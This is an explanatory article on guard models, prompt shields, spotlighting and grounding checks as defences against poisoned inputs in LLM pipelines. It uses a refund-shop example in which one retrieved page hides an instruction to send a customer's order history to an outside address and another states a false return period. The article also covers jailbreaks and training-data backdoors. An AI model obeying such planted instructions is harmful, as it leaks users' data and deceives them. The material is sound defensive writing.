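# Guard models, prompt shields and grounding checks as defences against poisoned inputs in LLM pipelines

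## What can go wrong in an LLM pipeline, and where do the checks sit?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what text comes next, given everything written so far. Most products that use LLMs give the model more than the user's question. A support assistant looks up help pages, an email assistant reads the inbox, and a coding assistant opens files that strangers wrote. An LLM pipeline is the chain from the user's request, through retrieval, model and tools, to the final answer or action. Anyone who can write to a page, message or file along that chain can put text in front of the model, and text that an attacker plants there is called a poisoned input.

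Developers place several kinds of check around the model. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels an input or output as safe or unsafe under a written policy. A prompt shield is a detector trained to find attempts to override instructions. A fact checker runs a grounding check, which tests whether each claim in an answer is supported by the grounding documents, the source texts the answer should be based on. Each tool detects a different problem, so its usefulness depends on what has gone wrong and where it sits in the pipeline.

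### One request, step by step

For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that answers from a collection of refund pages, some of which outsiders can edit. The assistant has one tool for looking up a customer's orders and another for sending messages. The shop's true return period is 30 days. A customer asks how long she has to return a kettle.

The software first searches for pages that might help. This technique, fetching documents for a question and placing them in the model's input, is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the usual method. One encoder turns the question $Q$ into a list of numbers, an embedding vector. Another does the same for every text $T$ in the collection, and the software scores each text against the question:

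$$S(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a measure of closeness such as cosine similarity. The $k$ texts with the highest scores go to the model. The score measures how well a text matches the question, not who wrote it or whether it is true.

Next the software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's question and the retrieved pages into one long text, which is the model's input. The model can answer straight away or call a tool. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) examines a design in which the model writes a structured tool call, the surrounding software executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. An LLM that calls tools and acts on their results over several steps is an agent. For the kettle, the agent looks up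 the order, finds the purchase date, and tells the customer that she has 30 days from that date.

### Why a model can obey a document

Suppose one of the retrieved pages, page A, contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The model may follow it even though the customer never asked for this.

An LLM can follow instructions planted in a document because it processes all text in the same way. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is only ever a "next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model predicts a continuation of the whole text, so a line from a refund page can influence the prediction just as a line from the system prompt can. Developers can mark off documents with tags or train the model to treat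 their contents as untrusted. Both make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but David C argues that they add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that has none of its own.

Security engineers often compare the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), makes this comparison in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because in both cases the attacker exploits an application that sends data and instructions through the same channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat a form entry as a command. LLMs have no equivalent, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will. The two sources agree on the mechanism,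 but David C is right to worry about what the comparison leads developers to expect, since those who expect a complete fix are likely to rely too heavily on whichever detector they can buy.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. They found that instructions on a web page could steer the assistant even when a person viewing the page could not see them. A plainer term for the attacker's text is a planted instruction, which is text in a document or tool result that tries to make the model obey the attacker instead of the user.

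A planted instruction does nothing until the pipeline retrieves it, and getting it retrieved is harder than many demonstrations suggest. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested malicious text in 11 standard search collections and found that natural user questions never retrieved it unless someone had optimised it for retrieval. The pipeline retrieves Page A easily because the page really is about refunds.

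### Harmful requests, planted instructions and false content

The customer is the victim in the case of page A, but much of the work on LLM safety concerns users who are themselves the adversary. A customer might ask the shop's assistant for help forging a receipt, or try to get it to ignore its rules. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct attack by the user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model will produce.

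*AgentVisor* (2026) contains a compact notation for the difference. Leaving out the history of earlier steps, the agent's next action is

$$T = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, C)$$

where $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the system prompt, $I_u$ the user's query and $C$ the content that the pipeline has fetched from outside. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and adds a malicious instruction to $I_u$. In indirect prompt injection $I_u$ is innocent and the malicious instruction sits in $C$. Vendors draw the same line for their customers. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, treats the hostile user and the trusted user with hostile content as separate threat models, and Microsoft calls the two "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks".

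A check on the user's prompt cannot detect malicious instructions that enter the model's input from elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, from March 2026, describes a scenario in which a finance analyst receives a link to an apparently trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The end of the web address contains hidden instructions, which the tool copies into the model's input. A classifier that checks only the analyst's request would correctly pass it, because she typed nothing unsafe.

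Page B, by contrast, states that the return period is 90 days. This is false content, meaning a planted statement that is untrue but contains no instruction. A RAG system is designed to answer from the documents, so a model that repeats the statement is working as intended.

Zou and colleagues showed that such statements can work even when the attacker can neither read the document collection nor query the model or the retriever. They planted five false texts for each target question in a collection of about 2.7 million clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The experiments date from the GPT-4 generation of models, and five texts per question is a generous number. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and its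 own attacks use a single text per question. Page B, one false page among the shop's true ones, is closer to that harder setting.

NIST classifies this kind of poisoning as indirect prompt injection, which is reasonable because in both attacks the attacker controls a document that the pipeline will read. In the notation above, both change only $C$. The distinction still matters for defence, because a prompt shield searches for commands and "returns are accepted for 90 days" is not a command. Zou and colleagues also separate the two attacks, partly because an injected instruction gives a detector something to find. Some attacks combine both, such as a page that tells the assistant to quote 90 days to every customer, where the planted text is an instruction but the harm is a false answer.

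Poisoned training data is a separate problem. An attacker plants text in the data used to train a model, for instance by buying expired web domains that a training set still links to. The trained model then has a flaw, such as a trigger phrase that switches off its restrictions. NIST separates these training-time attacks from attacks on a model already in use. The checks described here scan text as it passes through the pipeline and do not inspect the model itself, so they do not cover attacks that have already altered the model.

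### Where the checks sit

A request to the shop's assistant passes five points at which software can stop and inspect it.

| Checkpoint | What passes it in the shop | Check that usually sits there |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The customer's question | Guard model, and a prompt shield for jailbreaks |
| Retrieved document | Refund pages, including A and B | Prompt shield |
| Tool result | The order record | Prompt shield |
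| Proposed action | A request to send the order history to an outside address | Rules and classifiers that inspect the tool call and its arguments |
| Answer | "You have 90 days" | Guard model and fact checker |

Checks can catch the attack in page A when the pipeline retrieves the page and again if the model proposes to send the message. The later check does not need to detect the hidden line, because a rule against sending order data to unknown addresses applies whatever the model has read. The checks in the table offer much less protection against page B. The page contains no instruction for the prompt shield to find, its subject breaks no ordinary safety policy, and the assistant takes no suspicious action. Only the fact checker might catch it, and its verdict depends on which documents it compares the answer with.

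Products divide the route differently. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library, has separate stages for checking retrieved documents and steering the conversation, and puts fact checking after the model's answer. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common. A product with only those two may never inspect a refund page separately.

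An application may therefore check less than its vendor's feature list suggests. In Foundry, the settings a developer attaches to an agent replace those of the underlying model, and if the developer adds no control at the tool response, nothing scans what the tools return. Microsoft's groundedness check, still in preview, works for plain models but not yet for agents, so switching it on for a Foundry agent has no effect.

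The check also needs the document to be separate from the rest of the input. In the older version of Foundry, the default checks read the latest user message, and the developer must wrap retrieved text in document tags before Microsoft's detectors for indirect attacks and ungrounded answers can work on it. For tool results, Anthropic instead recommends passing the raw output to a small classifier, then to the main model only if the classifier reports no injection attempt.

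### How to count hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the shop tests a prompt shield on 1,050 refund pages, 50 of which carry planted instructions. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a planted instruction | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless pages | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, instead reports specificity, the share of safe content that a model allows through. Specificity is 100% minus the false alarm rate, so this detector's would be 98%.

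Many detectors produce a score and flag anything that scores above a set threshold, so both rates depend on that threshold. If the shop raises it, the same shield might flag only 40 of the planted instructions and 5 of the harmless pages, which lowers the detection rate to 80% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%. A detection rate quoted without its false alarm rate is close to meaningless, since a shield that flags every page detects 100% of attacks.

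The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. For page A, the goal is to get the order history out of the shop, and for page B, it is to have a customer told "90 days". Suppose the shop blocks every page the shield flags at the original threshold, and the assistant follows two of the five planted instructions that get past. The attack success rate is then 2 out of 50, or 4%, compared with the 10% that the shield missed. The success rate can also be higher than the miss rate, because flagged pages are not always blocked. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, the product that gave the general term its name, can either block a detected attack or only annotate it, and an annotated page still reaches the model.

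An attack success rate also depends on how much the attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. Attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and were told exactly which action to trigger. The organisers call this more permissive than typical real-world conditions. Someone planting a line in a shop's refund page would usually have to guess both the conversation and the action to trigger.

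## How does a guard model classify inputs and outputs?

Many of the guard models that developers can download today follow a design that Meta released in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose LLM with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to judge a conversation by writing "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard lets developers change the policy it enforces, and it distinguishes a user's request from an assistant's answer. Moderation services at the time, such as OpenAI's, each enforced a fixed policy and treated requests and answers as the same kind of text.

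### One judgement, step by step

Llama Guard's input is a single text with four parts. The first part states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's. The second is the policy, a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows. The third is the conversation to be judged, and the fourth is the output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

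Meta's own policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. In the shop, the software would insert the customer's question about her kettle as the conversation, and the guard should output "safe". If she asked for help forging a receipt, the guard should output "unsafe" and, on the next line, the code for criminal planning, which is "O3" in the paper's example.

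The developer can also get a score. An LLM assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token for Llama Guard. The software can therefore use the probability of "unsafe" as the first token:

$$s = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{task}, \text{policy}, \text{conversation})$$

The developer then sets a threshold for $s$. To get a score for one category, the developer deletes the other categories from the policy and runs the guard again.

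This score doesn't reliably match the chance that the text is harmful. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard from Alibaba, the gap was about 14 percentage points. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 therefore can't assume that nine in ten flagged items are harmful, and has to test thresholds on the application's own traffic to find one that works.

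Meta trained Llama Guard on little data: three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. To build the set, its researchers took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers, and asked Meta's red team (staff who attack systems to find their flaws) to label everything.

They also altered the examples so that the model would follow the policy in its input instead of memorising one list of categories. In some examples they deleted categories that the text did not violate, and in others they deleted the categories that it did violate and changed the correct label to "safe". The same sentence could therefore be unsafe under one policy and safe under another. A guard trained this way learns to detect whether text breaks a listed rule, which is a narrower task than detecting whether it is dangerous.

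Inan and colleagues tested whether giving Llama Guard a new list of categories changes its verdicts. They measured AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) against the detection rate as the threshold moves. A perfect detector scores 1. On a test set that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus a few examples of each. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856. Switching to OpenAI's categories helped, but adding examples helped more. Llama Guard's scores of about 0.95 on Meta's test set are less informative, because Meta drew that set from the same labelled pool as the training data.

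### Judging an answer is a different task

Llama Guard classifies both users' questions and assistants' answers, and the developer switches between the two tasks by changing a few words in the task description. A safe question can get an unsafe answer. In one example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. When the model classifies an answer, its input also includes the question, because an answer such as "yes, twice a day" can't be understood on its own.

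*The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models that uses Qwen3Guard as its judge, includes an example in which someone asks how to make a bomb and the assistant refuses. Qwen3Guard labels the exchange safe, which is correct for the answer even though the request was harmful.

Some newer guards label the prompt and the response at once. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety does this and can also list the safety categories violated. NVIDIA's human-labelled data contained few harmless prompts with harmful responses, so the company generated synthetic examples. Without such examples, a guard can learn to judge the response by the prompt. Lek and colleagues found signs of this in several guards, including WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The prompt changed the verdict on the response in roughly 30% of cases. Guards that use separate templates for the two tasks largely avoided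 the problem.

Harmful answers also seem harder to catch than harmful requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper from the developers of a competing guard, tested 15 models. On its robustness tests, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 38% of harmful inputs and 66% of harmful outputs. Llama Guard 4 missed 16% of the inputs and 69% of the outputs, but its low miss rate on inputs came with a false alarm rate of 24%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), from another developer, suggests that outputs are harder because a prompt written to attack a model often looks like an attack, whereas the harmful material in the resulting answer is harder to pick out.

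The pattern has exceptions. Many comparisons use F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ (the detection rate) in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The shop's hypothetical prompt shield, with 45 correct flags, 20 false alarms and 5 misses, would have an F1 of 0.78. NVIDIA reports an F1 of 0.82 for prompts and 0.74 for responses on WildGuard's test set. On XSTest, a set designed to provoke false alarms, the response score is higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.77 for prompts. Because a guard's scores for prompts and responses can differ widely, a shop that intends to check responses needs the response score, not just a single overall score.

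### Three ways to build the classifier

Llama Guard is a generative LLM, or text-writing model, that has been fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow task. Its main advantage is that the policy is ordinary text, which a developer can edit. Its disadvantage is that the application has to run a model with billions of parameters for every check.

A small encoder with a classification head is much cheaper. The encoder turns the whole text into a list of numbers $h$, much as the retrieval system does when it matches pages to a question. The head is a thin final layer that turns $h$ into one probability per class:

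$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$, and the softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model generates no text, so it needs only one pass through the text it classifies. But its classes are fixed, so if the shop wants a new category, someone has to collect examples and retrain the head. The systems compared in *BELLS-O* (2026) include two prompt shields of this kind, the 22-million-parameter and 86-million-parameter versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2.

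A probe needs no second language model at all. As the main LLM processes its input, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h_\ell + b)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The main model has already done the expensive work, so a probe adds almost no delay. It does require access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model through a web service usually doesn't have. A probe trained for one model also won't carry over to its replacement without retraining.

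Lek and colleagues propose a less common variant of the generative design. An ordinary guard estimates how likely a label is, given the text. Their LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and measures how well the model can restore them, first when told that the text is unsafe and then when told that it is safe:

$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}, \text{safe})$$

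A positive score means "unsafe". The score is meant to depend on the whole text, because a model that only has to predict one word can rely on a revealing fragment. In tests, the confidence of ordinary guards often rose to near certainty as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, whatever surrounded it. Several guards also became much less accurate when the decisive phrase came early in a long prompt and harmless filler followed. This matters for retrieved pages, which can be long and contain a planted line anywhere.

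### What newer guards add, and how they score

The most obvious change in guard models since 2023 is the growth in training data. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists 1.19 million training examples for Qwen3Guard, about 85 times as many as for the first Llama Guard. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025, accepts images as well as text.

Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for text that some policies would forbid and others allow. The application treats this text as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. In a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), switching the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode lowered its average score from 87.1 to 78.9.

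Other guards take their policy at run time. IBM's Granite Guardian outputs yes or no for a criterion that the developer writes, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons through a supplied policy before classifying the content. *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, from NVIDIA, gives "no financial advice" as an example of a rule a developer might add. Inan and colleagues had already described the first Llama Guard as adaptable to custom policies, although *TRACE* lists the whole Llama Guard family as not supporting custom categories. The makers of the newer models present custom policies as a main use.

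Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on six public datasets, three of prompts and three of responses. The table gives average scores for seven of the guards, multiplied by 100. F1 uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 84.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 78.1 |
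| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.8 | 35.7 |

LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, and its lead in F1 is too small to mean much. Size doesn't determine the ranking, since the largest model, Google's ShieldGemma 27B, comes last and Llama Guard 4 ranks below its smaller predecessor. The two Llama Guards, however, wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

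The same models score differently in other comparisons. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists an average F1 of 65.6 for ShieldGemma 27B on six response benchmarks, nearly double the figure above. It lists 80.2 for Nemotron 3.5 and 80.9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, which would make gpt-oss-safeguard one of the stronger choices. But *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, found that gpt-oss-safeguard and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard missed up to 75% of unsafe content, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard caught 84%.

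Part of the disagreement probably comes from the policies behind the labels. That last benchmark counts profanity and health misinformation as unsafe, and a guard whose policy is mainly about crime and violence will let much of both through. The benchmark also ranks guards by recall, which favours those that flag freely. A ranking is therefore useful to the shop only if the benchmark defines "unsafe" much as the shop does.

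Artificial Analysis made its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran each guard on 7,232 user prompts from three public datasets and gave each dataset equal weight in the average. gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma expect the developer to supply a policy, so Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for them. Their scores therefore partly depend on that policy's wording, and ShieldGemma had to apply a policy broader than the four categories Google advertises. The comparison includes no model answers, so it can't help a developer choose an output guard.

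IBM Research reports in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a leaderboard from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The leaderboard is independent of IBM, but it measures how well guards flag harmful prompts and responses, and a line planted in a refund page may not look like either. Scores on public test sets may also overstate the guards' accuracy, since Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found much lower accuracy on a small set of newly written prompts.

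### Pages A and B in front of a guard model

Suppose the shop runs its refund pages through Llama Guard, which can classify a user's message or an assistant's message. A refund page is neither, so the developer has to submit it as one or the other, most naturally as a message from the customer.

Most of Meta's six categories plainly don't apply to page A's hidden instruction. Criminal planning comes closest, but its description covers helping people commit crimes such as arson, kidnapping or theft. The instruction is a polite request to forward some records, which looks like routine office correspondence, so the guard can reasonably label it safe.

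A longer policy makes a guard more likely to flag page A. NVIDIA's policy for its Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard has 23 categories, including privacy and fraud, and a guard might flag the page under either if the line openly describes exposing a customer's data. But honest businesses also forward order records. Page A's request is an attack because an outsider wrote it and neither the shop nor the customer agreed to it. The guard has only the text to classify, and the text doesn't show who wrote it.

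General guards do catch some injected instructions. On a set of English prompt injections in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 4 caught 66%, Llama Guard 3 8B 71% and the 23-category Nemotron guard 85%. These rates are higher than the argument about page A might suggest, but the set contains only attacks, so it can't measure false alarms. Injections that are openly hostile or ask for something forbidden are also easier to catch with a content policy than a polite line about order records.

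Page B, which gives a false return period, falls into none of the six categories. NVIDIA's longer list includes misinformation, grouped with politics and conspiracy theories, but to apply that category the guard would need information that the true period is 30 days. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's knowledge is limited by its training data, and a small shop's returns policy is unlikely to be in that data. The guard has the same problem with the final answer, "You have 90 days", which is wrong but contains nothing unsafe.

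If the guard accepts custom policies at run time, the shop could add a rule that flags any return period other than 30 days, and the guard might then catch both page B and the false answer. But the shop would need a rule for each fact that an attacker might change, and it would have to update the rules whenever the facts changed. It uses retrieval to avoid putting every fact about its business into a prompt. For page A, the shop could add a rule against text that gives orders to the assistant, but a general guard would then be doing a prompt shield's job without the specialised training.

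Inan and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection could alter or bypass Llama Guard's judgement, because the guard is itself an LLM. In its policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis tells the model never to follow instructions inside the message it is judging. This precaution is sensible, but it is only more text in the same input, and David C's doubts about separating data from instructions apply to a guard as much as to the model it protects.

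### How harmless documents change the verdict

Even harmless documents can affect how a guard model classifies a request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a guard classifies a request the same way when retrieved text accompanies it. The study took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and combined each with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia, as a RAG system would. The passages were harmless and the queries were unchanged, so the classifications should have stayed the same.

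They call a changed verdict a flip. If $g(x)$ is the guard's verdict on a query $x$, and $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the same query with documents added, the flip rate over a set of queries $D$ is

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{|\{x \in D : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}|}{|D|}$$

For output guards, the researchers kept the answer $y$ fixed and compared $g(x, y)$ with $g(x_{\text{RAG}}, y)$. This comparison used 54,179 answers from eight LLMs.

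The flip rate measures only consistency, since a flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one. She et al. therefore also counted the flips that turned a right verdict into a wrong one. They already knew the right labels for the queries, and they checked 150 flips by hand for the answers.

| | Judging the query | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
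| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of the 150 checked |

The guards were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to act as guards. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries. Its verdict flipped in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those flips were for the worse, so the added passages made it miss roughly one in five harmful queries it had previously caught. On answers, however, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards. gpt-oss-20B ranked second best on queries but worst on answers, so a guard that is stable on one may not be stable on the other.

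One document caused most of the instability, and using ten raised the flip rate only slightly. For Llama Guard 4, though, the extra documents made the flips more harmful. With one document, about 55% of its flips on queries were from a correct classification to an incorrect one, and with ten, almost 95% were. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones reduced the flips for some guards and increased them for others. A different retrieval method lowered the flip rates, but many flips remained.

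The researchers then tested the guards on 1,569 harmless queries that often cause false alarms. Verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but here only a third of the flips were for the worse. Together, the two experiments suggest that harmless documents push these guards towards "safe". This reduces false alarms but also causes the guards to miss some harmful requests. The researchers offer two possible reasons, which they did not test. The guards may associate encyclopaedic text with safety, or they may default to "safe" when a longer input makes them less certain.

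Neither remedy they tried helped much. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. The smaller OpenAI model used up its token allowance before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out of that test. They also rewrote the guards' instructions to say that the input might contain retrieved documents and that the guard should ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on answers. But for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips on queries changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

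The study did not test poisoned documents. Every passage was ordinary Wikipedia text, and the harm came from the user's request. The results therefore don't show how often a guard would catch page A or B, or whether an attacker who chose the documents could cause more flips than chance retrieval did. If the shop gives the guard only the customer's question, it avoids the effect She and colleagues measured, but the refund pages then need a separate check.

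## How does a prompt shield look for instructions hidden in documents?

The shop's refund pages need a separate check, usually with a prompt shield. A guard model labels text by its content, whereas a prompt shield has to determine whether a passage is meant to direct the model and, if so, whether the user wanted the model to follow it.

### When is an instruction an attack?

A detector that flagged every command would flag nearly all harmless documents, because they are full of instructions. A scone recipe includes an instruction to preheat the oven, and a customer who asks the assistant for the recipe wants that line repeated. The shop's refund pages include instructions to print a label and pack the item in its original box.

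The hidden line in page A is a command too, but one meant for the assistant and not for a human reader.

The wording alone often doesn't show whether a command is an attack. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a polite request to find important emails and forward them to another address. This may be an ordinary task if a user types it, but it is an attack if it arrives inside a stranger's email. Zarfati therefore describes the target as any "out of place" command, which depends on the text's source as well as its content. Jailbreaks are easier to recognise because they tend to use stock phrases about ignoring rules or taking on a new persona.

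Some harmful instructions don't come from attackers. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, point out that an overeager model may carry out instructions meant for human readers. A refund page might include an instruction for staff to forward each order record to the warehouse, and the assistant might do this during a customer's chat.

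The user can also make a document's instructions legitimate. If the customer says "follow the steps on the returns page and start my return", she has authorised the page's instructions, at least for that task. A detector that receives only the page can't take her request into account.

### Prompt Shields: separate fields for the user and the documents

Microsoft's Prompt Shields addresses part of this problem by having the application state where each text came from. The request has two fields, `userPrompt` for the user's text and `documents` for a list of outside texts. The response contains a true-or-false verdict for the prompt and another for each document. If the shop submits five refund pages and only page A is flagged, it can discard page A and answer from the other four.

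The definition of an attack differs between the two fields. Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering* lists four kinds of attack for user prompts: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversation turns, role-play and encoded text. For documents, it lists six kinds of command: manipulated content, access to systems, information gathering, making the model unusable, fraud and malware. Page A's line falls under information gathering, while Page B falls under none of the six. A command telling the assistant to quote 90 days to everyone would fall under manipulated content.

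Even when the source of a text is known, it can be hard to judge whether the text is an attack. Microsoft's example of a document attack is a line asking for a post on the company blog about a security breach. But a communications manager might send a colleague the same line, and the colleague might want the assistant to act on it. Zarfati mentions machine learning and natural language processing but says little else about how the classifier distinguishes such cases.

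The shop can check the customer's question as soon as she sends it, but it can check the refund pages only after retrieval. Microsoft Foundry scans for document attacks at the user input and at the tool response. The user-input scan has to catch page A if the shop's own code retrieves it and puts it in the prompt, while the tool-response scan has to catch it if an agent fetches it with a tool. Microsoft offers the tool checkpoints only for agents and still labels them a preview.

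Scanning the page on arrival matters because even a plain text file can carry a planted instruction (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a maximum of 10,000 characters for the prompt and five documents per request, so a search that returned ten pages would need two requests.

### Spotlighting marks the text and gives no verdict

Microsoft also offers spotlighting, which changes how outside text looks in the model's input so that the model is more likely to treat it as data. Spotlighting produces no score and flags nothing, so it has no detection rate. A Microsoft caption misleadingly describes switching it on "to detect potential indirect prompt injection attacks".

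Hines and colleagues describe three versions. Each changes the document and adds a note to the system prompt that explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document.
- Datamarking puts a marker throughout the document, for instance in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole document into another representation, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

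Researchers tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 generated documents containing variations on one simple attack, an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction in roughly 50 to 60% of cases when summarising. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. On question answering, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

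The zero attack success rate for encoding may partly reflect a model's difficulty reading the encoded text, which would also make it harder to follow instructions hidden there. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text. GPT-4 decoded well enough that most tasks didn't suffer, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Datamarking did no measurable harm to GPT-3.5-Turbo on four standard language benchmarks.

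The test was also easy in some respects, because the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. A normal summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failure. The attack in Page A is subtler, because the assistant could answer the customer's question correctly and also send her order history away.

An attacker who knows the marking scheme may be able to imitate it, which is why Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters in practice. They suggest a new random marker for every request. If the marker has $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, the chance of guessing it is

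$$\frac{1}{N^k}$$

An attacker trying to forge a random marker of five characters, each drawn from a set of 30, has about a 1 in 24 million chance of guessing it. However, the model can still read an instruction planted in the document and obey it.

Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. They compare it to old telephone networks, which sent voices and control tones over the same wire at different frequencies. Using separate frequencies prevented accidental interference but did not stop callers who deliberately imitated the tones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. It seemed to work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If that is right, the protection depends partly on how the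 attacker words the instruction. According to the paper, the method will probably work poorly in some languages.

In the July 2025 version of Prompt Shields, spotlighting uses base64 encoding and is off by default. Microsoft warns that it adds tokens, which can raise the cost and push a long document over the model's input limit.

### Llama Prompt Guard and its narrower second version

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard, a small encoder with a classification head, is a prompt shield that developers can download and run themselves.

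The first version, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* from July 2024, labelled text as benign, jailbreak or injection. It defines an injection as an out-of-place command or an instruction directed at an LLM, such as a line on a website asking the model to recommend one product over all others. Meta advised developers to filter users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users need to be able to give instructions. For third-party text it advised filtering for both jailbreaks and injections, because nobody expects a web page to contain anything that looks like a prompt. This was a simple way to take the source into account, and the injection label fits page A well.

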